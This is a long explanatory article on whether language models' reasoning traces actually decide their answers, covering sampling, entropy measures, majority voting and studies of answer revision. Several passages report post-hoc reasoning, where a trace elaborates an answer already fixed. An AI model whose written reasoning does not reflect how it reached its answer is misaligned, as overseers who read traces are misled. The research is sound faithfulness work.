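# Answer revision and backtracking in long reasoning traces

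## What it means for a reasoning trace to decide the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and the large AI companies now all sell models of this kind. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, tries a method, checks a result, and occasionally writes "wait" and retracts an earlier statement. The trace reads like a person thinking a problem through, but for some prompts the evidence suggests that the model would have given the same answer without writing it.

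The way reasoning models are trained does not settle whether their traces decide their answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) attributes the progress of these models mainly to reinforcement learning, which rewards traces that end in correct answers. For R1-Zero, the precursor of the open model DeepSeek-R1, the rewards depended on accuracy and format. Neither measures whether the working produced the answer, so a trace receives the same reward whether it led to the correct answer or merely accompanied it.

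### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

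p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens' scores differ by 1 and all other tokens are ignored, a model at temperature 1 picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At temperature 0.6 it does so 84% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Many experiments also set a top-p value, such as 0.95, which limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0.6 and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 0.8, both with a top-p of 0.95. Comparisons of how often two models change their answers should start with these settings, because a higher temperature alone will usually make answers more varied.

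A single sampled token can change a model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it answers Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it answers King Charles. The answer is close to certain once the model has written the year, so its confidence in its last few words doesn't show that the answer was still open a sentence earlier.

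Apart from small numerical noise, the only randomness in a run comes from sampling the tokens. The model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, depend only on those tokens and the prompt. Two runs with the same prompt and the same trace up to some sentence therefore have the same probabilities for what comes next, so an experimenter can copy a trace up to that sentence and have the model generate the rest again. A rollout is one complete sampled run, including both the trace and the answer.

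This also limits the sense in which a model's answer can be fixed in advance. If 100 rollouts from one prompt end in two different answers, the prompt alone did not determine the answer. It also depended on tokens sampled during the rollout, possibly in the first few sentences.

### Two hypotheses, and the ground between them

According to the precommitment hypothesis, the model's answer is fixed before the trace begins or very soon after, and the rest of the trace elaborates it. Lanham and colleagues used an older term, post-hoc reasoning, for reasoning that a model produces after the conclusion is already guaranteed. They also pointed out that sampling the reasoning before the answer does not make the reasoning the cause of the answer.

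In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". Directly after the prompt, a classifier reading the model's activations assigned over 90% probability to one option. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the classifier's output did not change. There is some evidence that the same happens with actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning tokens.

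The rival hypothesis is that the reasoning in the trace determines the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation at each token, and some problems need more. Writing down an intermediate result makes it available to every later step. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 28% without written reasoning and 43% with it, and the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time. Boppana and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Early in the trace, reading the answer from the model's activations or making it answer immediately gave results not much better than chance. Both methods improved gradually as the trace continued.

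If the answer is fixed early, then cutting the trace short, rewriting the rest of it or planting an error in it should not change the answer, but if the trace decides the answer, each of these interventions should change it. Most results fall between these two predictions.

How often the working changes the answer depends partly on the question. In the experiment where the working often changed the answer on AQuA, it did so less than 10% of the time on three easier science tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) replaced one step of a correct solution with a wrong one and had Gemma-2-9B-IT continue from there. The model gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam-style knowledge questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error inserted varied across the three, so the raw percentages overstate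 how well difficulty explains the gap, but the order stayed the same when Jia and Mu matched the errors.

A model can also settle on an answer partway through the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharpest jump in confidence came after 13–23% of the trace for one model and after 43–68% for another. In other cases, the trace narrows an already small set of candidate answers. In the forecasting study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer a model gave without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of test questions, and the reasoning mostly concentrated probability on the leading candidate.

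Some influences on the answer build up gradually, with no single point in the trace deciding it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint towards a wrong answer, removed the hint from the prompt, and let the model continue from successive points in those traces. The more of the hinted trace they kept, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices along the way and the trace carries that bias to the answer.

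The number of cases of each sort that a study finds depends heavily on which questions it keeps. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics questions that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model already answered correctly with no reasoning. These choices make sense for studying how a trace affects the answer, but the resulting samples cannot be used to estimate how often traces matter on ordinary questions.

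### Four readings of the "current answer"

To say that an answer was fixed by some point in the trace, we need to know what the model's answer was at that point. There are at least four ways to define it, and they can give different answers. In the following invented trace, the question is 47 + 38 + 26 + 59, with the options 140, 155, 160 and 170.

1. Adding from the left, 47 + 38 = 75.
2. 75 + 26 = 101, and 101 + 59 = 160.
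3. So the total is 160.
4. Let me check by adding the tens first: 40 + 30 + 20 + 50 = 140.
5. The 7 and the 8 bring that to 155.
6. The 6 and the 9 bring it to 170.
7. That isn't 160. The slip was at the start, because 47 + 38 is 85.
8. The total is 170.

An experimenter who stops the trace at the end of sentence 4, when the model has made the slip and just begun the check, might plausibly get any of these four results.

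| Reading | How to obtain it | Result after sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Find the last answer the trace put forward | 160 |
| Forced answer | End the trace here and make the model answer at once | 140 |
| Answer distribution | Let the model continue from here 100 times and count the final answers | 170 in 88 rollouts, 160 in 12 |
| Probe | Apply a classifier to the model's activations | 155 |

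The stated answer, 160, is the only candidate answer so far, meaning an answer in the text at which the model could plausibly have stopped. The 140 doesn't qualify because it is only a subtotal. But a model that has to answer immediately may well give 140, since it is the latest result in the text and one of the listed options. If allowed to continue, the model usually finishes the check and finds the error, so most continuations end in 170.

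A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from a model's activations. It can output a subtotal, such as the 155, as if the model had decided on it. Just before a model writes a number, its activations have to carry that number, and in many training traces that number is the final answer, so the probe can learn to predict whichever number comes next. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested for this effect at the token before a model named a wrong candidate. The classifiers identified the candidate about to be named 97% of the time and the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The order reversed with another model, task and type of classifier, so the effect isn't general and researchers need to test for it in each setup.

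Real traces show the same kind of disagreement. Bogdan and colleagues followed a model as it worked out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first pursued the answer 20, because five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. When they let the model continue from each sentence, accuracy jumped at sentence 13. When they forced an answer at that point, accuracy was zero, because the model had chosen the right method but had not yet computed anything with it.

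The stated answer is what a reader of the trace would believe at that point, and it takes almost no effort to collect. The forced answer shows what the model can do with the text it has so far. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer after every step to get an "answer trajectory" for the whole trace, a popular measurement that takes little compute. Its weakness is that the model would not have stopped at those points by itself, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this interruption is why forced answers lagged behind their probes in smaller models.

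The answer distribution shows which answers the run is likely to reach, including through repairs the model has yet to make, but estimating it takes a lot of compute. A trace in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens per trace. Boppana and colleagues considered that prohibitive for the largest models, although Macar and colleagues did run 100 continuations per sentence on a version of DeepSeek-R1. A trained probe takes little compute and doesn't interrupt the trace, but it shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, not whether the model uses it.

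No single measurement can establish precommitment. If nearly all rollouts from the prompt end in the same answer, and the model also gives that answer when forced to answer at the very start, the trace was probably dispensable. If the rollouts agree but the early forced answers are wrong, the trace may be necessary even though its result is predictable, as in a long multiplication done correctly. If the rollouts end in different answers, the sampling during the trace determines which one the model reaches, even if the forced answer at the start matches the most common one.

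### Which models allow these measurements

Reading the stated answer requires the raw trace. Forcing an answer or resampling from the middle also requires a way to make the model continue from a partial trace, and a probe requires the model's weights. In practice, this restricts the work to open-weight models, whose weights are public. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model to show its traces. Most later studies use R1, smaller models trained on its output, Qwen models, or OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

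Outsiders mostly can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI announced a solution to a well-known open problem in mathematics in 2026, it released a rewritten summary of the trace. The experiments can't use a summary, because the model computed its answer from different tokens, and continuing from the summary would start a different run. Outsiders can still send a closed model the same prompt many times and count the final answers. This shows how far the prompt alone determines the answer, but not where in the trace the rest is determined.

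So the evidence comes mainly from models that are smaller or older than the ones most people now use. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about reasoning models, especially the smaller open ones, may not carry over to the newest products. Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, and Boppana and colleagues could decode the answer earlier in the trace as model size increased within the DeepSeek-R1 family. From these results, one would guess that today's strongest models settle on an answer earlier than the open models in these studies do on the same questions. That guess doesn't extend to problems on which a frontier model needs a very long trace, because small open models mostly cannot solve them and outsiders cannot see the traces of the models that can.

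## Sampling one prompt many times to see how far its answers spread

The first measurement to make requires no access to the model's weights or reasoning trace. The experimenter sends the same prompt N times with the same settings, extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts how often each answer occurs. These frequencies estimate the model's answer distribution for that prompt.

Two numbers summarise it. One is the share of the most common answer. The other is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is:

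H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a. The entropy is 0 when every rollout agrees and 1 bit when two answers split evenly. If 60 of 100 rollouts give one answer and 40 give another, the top share is 60% and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the other 40 instead split evenly among four answers, the top share is still 60% but the entropy rises to 1.77 bits.

### How many rollouts, and which ones count

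If a share p of N rollouts gives a particular answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 60% on 100 rollouts, that is about 5 points, so the true share could plausibly lie between 50% and 70%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Even when every rollout gives the same answer, the model may still give other answers too rarely for them to appear in the sample.

| Rollouts | Standard error on a 60% share | Largest share an unseen answer could still have (95% confidence) |
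|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 points | 31% |
| 16 | 12 points | 17% |
| 50 | 7 points | 6% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 0.7% |

Small samples also overstate the leading answer's share. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one in a sample of eight rollouts makes up 64% of them on average.

Mistakes in extracting answers can look like spread. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options per question. Four remained after Althoubi excluded replies that the grading software could not match to an option. On open-ended questions, the software has to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer, or the entropy comes out too high.

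Rollouts that hit the token limit cause the opposite problem, since they end without an answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on a few GPQA-Diamond questions. No runs produced an answer with a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and 59% did with 8,192. Rollouts of one prompt can differ a lot in length, so dropping the unfinished runs leaves a table of the answers that short traces reach. The table should also include the number of missing answers.

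### Why the spread has to come through the tokens

Identical text gives identical probabilities, so two rollouts of one prompt can diverge only where sampling picks different tokens. If they end in different answers, something in the sampled text caused the difference, but not necessarily the first token that differed. One run may begin with "Okay" and the other with "Alright", while the choice that changed the answer comes 2,000 tokens later.

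Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it should produce the same text every time, but on shared servers it often does not. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, which shifts the model's token scores very slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rules out erratic graphics processors as the cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times, gave identical results to the last bit. In *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, msuiche reports that the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts, all the same for the first 102 tokens.

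The effect of batch and hardware settings on a model's output varies in size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that Qwen3-8B answered under greedy decoding in five batch settings. Only the batch of 8 changed the text, starting at token 58; batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running the prompt alone. Reasoning models seem to be especially sensitive, because the two highest-scoring candidates for the next token are often nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, across 12 hardware and batch settings. This variation occurred with 16-bit numbers and almost vanished with 32-bit numbers.

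Even here, the noise affects the answer mostly by changing the text. A rounding difference is far too small to change a confident answer of 19 to 20, but it can flip a near-tie between two words, after which the model continues a different trace. At temperatures above zero, rounding adds little to the randomness from sampling, so it hardly affects the table. It matters for greedy runs and for any experiment that relies on replaying a run exactly.

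*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 runs of each of 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks. Scores varied so much between runs that, on one question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of run pairs. For several strategies, the spread was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and the paper concludes that token sampling is not a sufficient explanation. But all the strategies ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a closed model available only through the provider's servers, and some strategies call it many times and make random choices of their own. The experiment therefore shows that temperature 0 does not make such a system repeatable, which is a good reason to run single-prompt measurements on one's own hardware where possible. In the paper's breakdown of the variance in scores on individual questions, shifts affecting a whole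 run at once account for about 1%. Roughly a quarter remains after fitting the task, the system, the question and how each system does on each question, and most of that is presumably the same system getting the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

### What agreement does not show

All 100 rollouts can give the same answer either because the model had the answer from the start or because it computes the answer reliably each time, as in the long multiplication mentioned earlier. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to interfere with the trace or ask for the answer without one.

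On multiple-choice questions, rollouts can also agree because the model favours a position in the list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, put 48 GPQA-Diamond questions to two OpenAI models, 50 times each, in the original order and in two shuffled orders. The most common answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for the larger gpt-4.1. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. In a sense, this habit commits a model before it writes anything, though more to a letter than to a claim. Neither model is a reasoning model, and long traces may weaken the habit, but shuffling the options between rollouts is an easy precaution.

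### When the answer itself is the random draw

The opposite mistake is to credit the trace with all of the spread. A rollout contains two kinds of draw, which Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, separate in one formula:

m(a) = Σ_z π(z) π(a | z)

The probability m(a) of ending in answer a is a sum over all possible traces z, where each term is the probability of writing z times the probability of giving answer a after it. A 60/40 split can therefore arise in two different ways. 60% of traces may lead firmly to one answer and 40% firmly to the other, or every trace may leave the matter open, so that the model draws its answer 60/40 at the end whatever it has written. A request to name a colour might well produce the second pattern, with the model writing in its trace that any colour will do and then picking one.

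One can test whether a finished trace determines the answer by holding the trace fixed and sampling only the answer again, say 20 times. If all 20 answers agree, the trace determined the answer. If the answers split 60/40 after every trace, differences between the traces had no effect on the answer. Each resample takes only a few tokens when the answer is a letter or a number, but more when the model writes out a worked solution after its trace, because the resample then includes new reasoning.

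Published evidence is indirect, but it suggests that answers vary mainly because the traces differ, rather than because of chance in drawing the final answer. Bahuguna sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and recorded how much more probable the chosen letter was than the best other letter at the moment the model wrote it. Even among samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median odds in favor of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one, and about three quarters had odds above 22,000 to one. Redrawing the letter would almost never have changed those answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isn't a reasoning model, though it wrote about 600 tokens before answering. The odds would also be enormous if the model had settled on an option only in the sentence before the letter, so the figures show that the decision came before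 the letter but not how long before.

### Dividing the spread between early and late sentences

Entropy makes it possible to say how much of the spread the opening of a trace accounts for. Write S for the first i sentences. Then

H(A) = I(A; S) + H(A | S)

The last term is the average entropy that remains once the opening is known. The middle term is the mutual information between the answer and the opening, which is the amount by which knowing the opening reduces the entropy. The identity holds exactly for any i.

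Suppose a prompt's answers split 60/40 between X and Y, and the model opens with one of two plans, each half the time. After the first plan, 95% of rollouts end in X and 5% in Y. After the second, 25% end in X and 75% in Y. The overall share of X is the average of 95% and 25%, which is 60%.

- Before the plan is known, the entropy is 0.97 bits.
- After the first plan it is 0.29 bits, and after the second 0.81 bits, which averages 0.55 bits.
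- The choice of plan therefore accounts for 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42 bits, or 43% of the total.

The other 57% depends on text the model writes after choosing its plan. That figure is an average over the two plans, and the first nearly settles the answer while the second leaves it fairly open. The drop in entropy within a single run also doesn't show whether the likely answer has changed. A run on the second plan has lost just 0.16 bits, yet its likely answer has changed from X to Y.

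The opening's part is zero at i = 0, because the prompt is the same in every rollout, and can only stay level or rise as i grows. Once S is the whole trace, any remaining entropy comes from the final draw. If the model commits within the first few sentences, the remaining entropy falls close to zero there. For a prompt with no spread, every term in the identity is zero, so it gives no information about commitment.

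These terms are easy to misestimate because the first three sentences will probably be worded differently in each of 100 independent rollouts. Each opening then has exactly one answer, so the remaining entropy appears to be zero and the opening appears to account for all of the spread. One fix is to group the openings, as the example does with its two plans. Grouping discards detail, so the result is a lower limit on what the full opening accounts for. Grouping also can't prove that the plan caused the answer, because runs that choose the second plan may already have misread the question in their first sentence.

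The other way is to resample from inside the trace, continuing many times from each opening. Too few continuations cause a milder form of the same error. With ten per opening and two fairly common answers, the estimate of the remaining entropy is about 0.07 bits too low on average, which overstates how much the opening reduces the entropy.

### Majority voting and errors that repeat

Practitioners also use the table of answers for majority voting, or self-consistency, which returns the most common answer from several runs of the prompt. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be returned, so it helps when that answer is right. If each rollout is right 60% of the time and there is only one wrong answer, a vote over 15 rollouts is right 79% of the time. If each rollout is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time.

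On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen's overall accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because some of the losses were tiny and accuracy rose a great deal on a minority of questions.

Agreement is a weak sign of correctness for larger models too. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, at 50 samples per question. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every comparison but never reached 0.6. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA-Diamond question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't log model versions, so the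 exact figure is uncertain, but in a smaller rerun with a fixed version, gpt-4.1 was also more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini and no more accurate. Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate on high-agreement questions from 39% to 28%.

A model can make the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 sampled answers all match the greedy answer and that answer is wrong. On a science test, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common in larger models, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. A detector that flags questions with scattered answers cannot detect self-consistent errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. By the table above, another answer could still have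 an 18% share after 15 matching samples, so some of these errors may be less consistent than the label suggests.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a long reasoning trace. Althoubi set out to do that with Qwen3 models, which can run with a reasoning mode on or off using the same weights. The experiment covered versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, plus four comparison models, on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question. The main measure is a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical:

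C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a question, and n_a is the number of those that give the wrong answer a. If six wrong answers are split 4, 1 and 1 among three different answers, C = 12/30 = 0.4.

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13 in the match rate. On GPQA-Diamond, the 8-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 0.65 to 0.77. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. Althoubi reports a p-value of 0.00098 for a rise in all ten, which assumes the comparisons are independent, but they come from two sizes of one model family. The agreement in direction is still fairly convincing.

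Longer traces produced less varied errors, even though they contained thousands more random draws. This is evidence against treating a long trace as a random walk in which small errors accumulate. The result is consistent with either the model misreading the question before it starts writing or its working reliably going wrong in the same place, and counting answers can't distinguish the two. With reasoning off, the Qwen models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per answer, compared with 6,300 with it on, so the comparison isn't between working and no working.

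On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the available accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, even though voting relies on scattered errors and reasoning models' errors are more concentrated. Althoubi attributes this to reasoning also shrinking the set of questions where fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average in comparisons using the same weights. None of the 280 combinations tested for weighting votes by confidence signals beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. Althoubi proposes that the concentration of errors explains why agreement fails as a sign of correctness, for which Bahuguna found no mechanism. It can only be part of the explanation, because agreement was also misleading in Bahuguna's two models, which had no reasoning training.

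### Choosing prompts by their spread

Experiments on what determines a model's answer usually need prompts on which the answer varies, so researchers often select for them, as Bogdan and colleagues did with their ten mathematics questions. This filter can remove most of a test set. In *Route-Verify-Vote*, Xiao (2026) ran a Qwen model 16 times on each of 1,000 reasoning questions. All 16 answers agreed on 457 questions, and the two most common answers differed by at most two votes on only 90. A study restricted to those 90 would cover 9% of the questions.

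Suppose that changing a planning sentence shifts the answer distribution by 20 points on those 90 questions. The average shift over the whole test is then 1.8 points if the change has no effect on the other 910, but it may well have some effect there. On some of the unanimous questions, the model would give the same answer with no trace at all. On others, it works the answer out correctly every time but would fail if someone corrupted a step. Filtering for mixed answers discards both kinds, so the remaining sample can't show how common either is.

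Selecting prompts on a small sample adds a second error. If a filter keeps a prompt when at least two of eight rollouts depart from the most common answer, a prompt whose true split is 95/5 passes 6% of the time, and one at 90/10 passes 19%. Most tests contain many nearly settled prompts, so a good part of the "mixed" set may have passed only by luck, and its spread will shrink on the next measurement. Measuring the spread on fresh rollouts keeps that luck from inflating the result.

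Comparing two models is also difficult because each is uncertain about different questions. Althoubi had a similar problem, since the collision index is defined only for questions that a model gets wrong at least twice. On MATH-500, that left 25 questions for the smaller Qwen model with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Restricting both settings to their shared questions preserved the direction of the result in all nine comparisons with enough data, but changed some of the sizes considerably. The larger model's rise shrank from 0.18 to 0.09 on one multiple-choice set, and the smaller model's rise grew from 0.04 to 0.14 on one mathematics set.

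## Counting the answers a trace states and how often they change

Sampling a prompt many times shows the model's final answers, but not whether it changed its answer along the way. If 100 rollouts all end in 170, the model may have settled on 160 in 30 of them and then corrected itself. To find out, an experimenter has to list the answers stated in each trace and check whether they differ. Two studies have done this on thousands of traces.

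### What counts as a candidate answer

Both studies use a second language model, called a judge, to pick out the candidate answers in a trace. Searching the trace for its final answer would miss the answers the first model dropped, and collecting every number would yield mostly intermediate results.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this as follows:

1. Split the trace at its line breaks and number the lines.
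2. Give the judge the problem and the numbered lines, and tell it not to solve the problem or assess correctness.
3. Have the judge work out which quantity the problem asks for.
4. Have it return the line number and value for every line that gives this quantity, or gives something one trivial step away from it. If the problem asks for the last three digits of N and a line states that N = 123456, the judge records 456.
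5. Record restatements as new entries, even when the value is the same.
6. Mark each value right or wrong with a separate rule-based program.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They count a sentence that gives an answer only if the model could plausibly stop there, as in the first section's definition. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, but a question about X does not, nor does "maybe the answer is X" unless the sentence goes on to adopt the guess. Their judge first lists every answer the trace proposes, including rejected ones. A program then tags each sentence that contains one of these answers, and the judge selects the tagged sentences in which the model settles on an answer. For multiple-choice questions, the program tags option letters instead, and must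 skip the "A" in "A benzene ring".

Kang and colleagues use a looser standard than Cheng and colleagues. They instruct human checkers to accept "So the answer is 5?" as a candidate, and their judge can also record a bare calculation that produces the requested quantity. Cheng and colleagues exclude both.

The judge's instructions affect the change rate even in the short addition trace from the first section. Under the looser standard, sentences 2, 3, 6 and 8 all give a total (160, 160, 170 and 170), so one of three transitions changes the answer, a rate of 33%. The stricter standard would probably keep only sentences 3 and 8, so the only transition changes the answer, a rate of 100%.

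### Checking the judge

Kang and colleagues showed four people the 426 candidate sentences that the judge had extracted from 100 traces, with each problem and its solution. The checkers accepted 94% of them. This measures only precision, the share of extractions that are correct, because nobody searched the traces for candidates the judge had missed. The checkers also did not see the text around each sentence.

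As a second check, Kang and colleagues tried four combinations of judge model and prompt. The first candidate answer tended to appear at a similar point in the trace under all four. They compared the overall distributions of positions, so two judges could still have picked different lines in the same trace.

Cheng and colleagues labelled 60 traces from one model by hand. Against these labels, their judge's precision was 0.91 on mathematics and 0.87 on multiple-choice questions. Its recall, the share of true candidates it found, was 0.79 on mathematics and 0.91 on multiple choice. They had also used these traces to refine the judge's prompts, so it probably performs a little worse on new ones.

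A missed candidate usually does no harm, because the model repeats most answers several times. But if the model states an answer once and then abandons it, a judge with a recall of 0.79 has roughly a one in five chance of missing it, and the trace then counts as one whose answer never changed.

A false extraction has the opposite effect. If the judge records a subtotal between two statements of the right answer, it adds two changes that never happened, one from right to wrong and one back. Six percent of 426 candidates is about 25 false extractions, in a sample with about 326 transitions. If each had created two false changes, they would make up 15% of the transitions, which is more than the total share of changes that Kang and colleagues found. Most of the errors must have been harmless, but a change rate of a few percent is small enough for the judge's mistakes to distort it. Since changes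 are rare, human checkers would be more useful reading every transition that the judge marks as a change.

### How often reflections change the answer

Kang and colleagues ran eight open-weight reasoning models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts: 32 on each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, four on each of 83 problems from the AMC (an easier American competition), and one on each of the 675 problems in Olympiad Bench and the 500 in MATH-500. They call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and sort reflections into five types.

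| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Changed, still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Changed for the worse |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory for every model and problem set, and corrective reflections mostly made up less than 2%. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer (15% to 41% when calculated from the token counts in the appendix), but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates.

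The small share of corrective reflections and the small gain in accuracy are closely linked. Within one trace, the number of changes from wrong to right minus the number from right to wrong is 1 if the trace starts wrong and ends right, −1 if it starts right and ends wrong, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all traces, this difference equals the gain in accuracy from first candidate to last. Qwen3-8B gained about 3.3 points over its whole pool of rollouts and averaged about four transitions per trace, so its net corrections were about 0.8% of transitions. The share of corrective reflections therefore had to be below 2% unless the model also changed many right answers to wrong ones.

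Since accuracy rose, changes from right to wrong must have been rarer than corrections. Any other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. These don't affect accuracy, but they are evidence about whether the model's answer was set in advance.

The gain also looks larger as a share of the traces whose first candidate was wrong. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong in 18.8% of cases on average, and reflection reduced that by a net 3.5 points, about a fifth. Across the eight models, the reduction ranges from 7% to 19%. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result by letting three models continue from wrong candidates. Between 16% and 17% of the continuations ended in the right answer, while 72% to 80% ended in the same wrong one. They used only prompts on which the model had proposed the right answer in some rollout, so the correction rate for all wrong candidates would probably be lower.

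Averaged over the eight models, the gains were 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and on the AMC, 2.1 on AIME 2025, 3.8 on MATH-500 and about 6 on Olympiad Bench. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but Olympiad Bench answers can be expressions or sets of values, so a model may state a correct answer in a form that the grading program rejects. If it later restates the answer in an accepted form, that would count as a correction.

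### Why training on reflections helps anyway

If reflections rarely change an answer, it is odd that models trained on long traces perform so much better. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

They started with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and had stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers, closed it there, and had the model that wrote it produce a final answer. To keep the comparison fair, each of the six resulting training sets had 28 million tokens, so the number of questions ranged from 6,754 in the set with the shortest traces to 3,405 in the set with the longest.

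With Qwen3-8B's traces, models trained on the sixth cut scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on the first. More accurate first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3, even though the models trained on the sixth cut wrote an extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces the gain was 3.8 points, with 2.65 from first candidates and 1.15 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the model several ways to solve a problem, which helps its first attempt at new problems. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

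In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tried to teach correction. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one trace with a corrective reflection and one that only confirmed the right answer. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from 0% to 100% corrective. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points between mixtures. After a wrong candidate answer, the next was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, and a larger share of corrective traces did not raise this rate.

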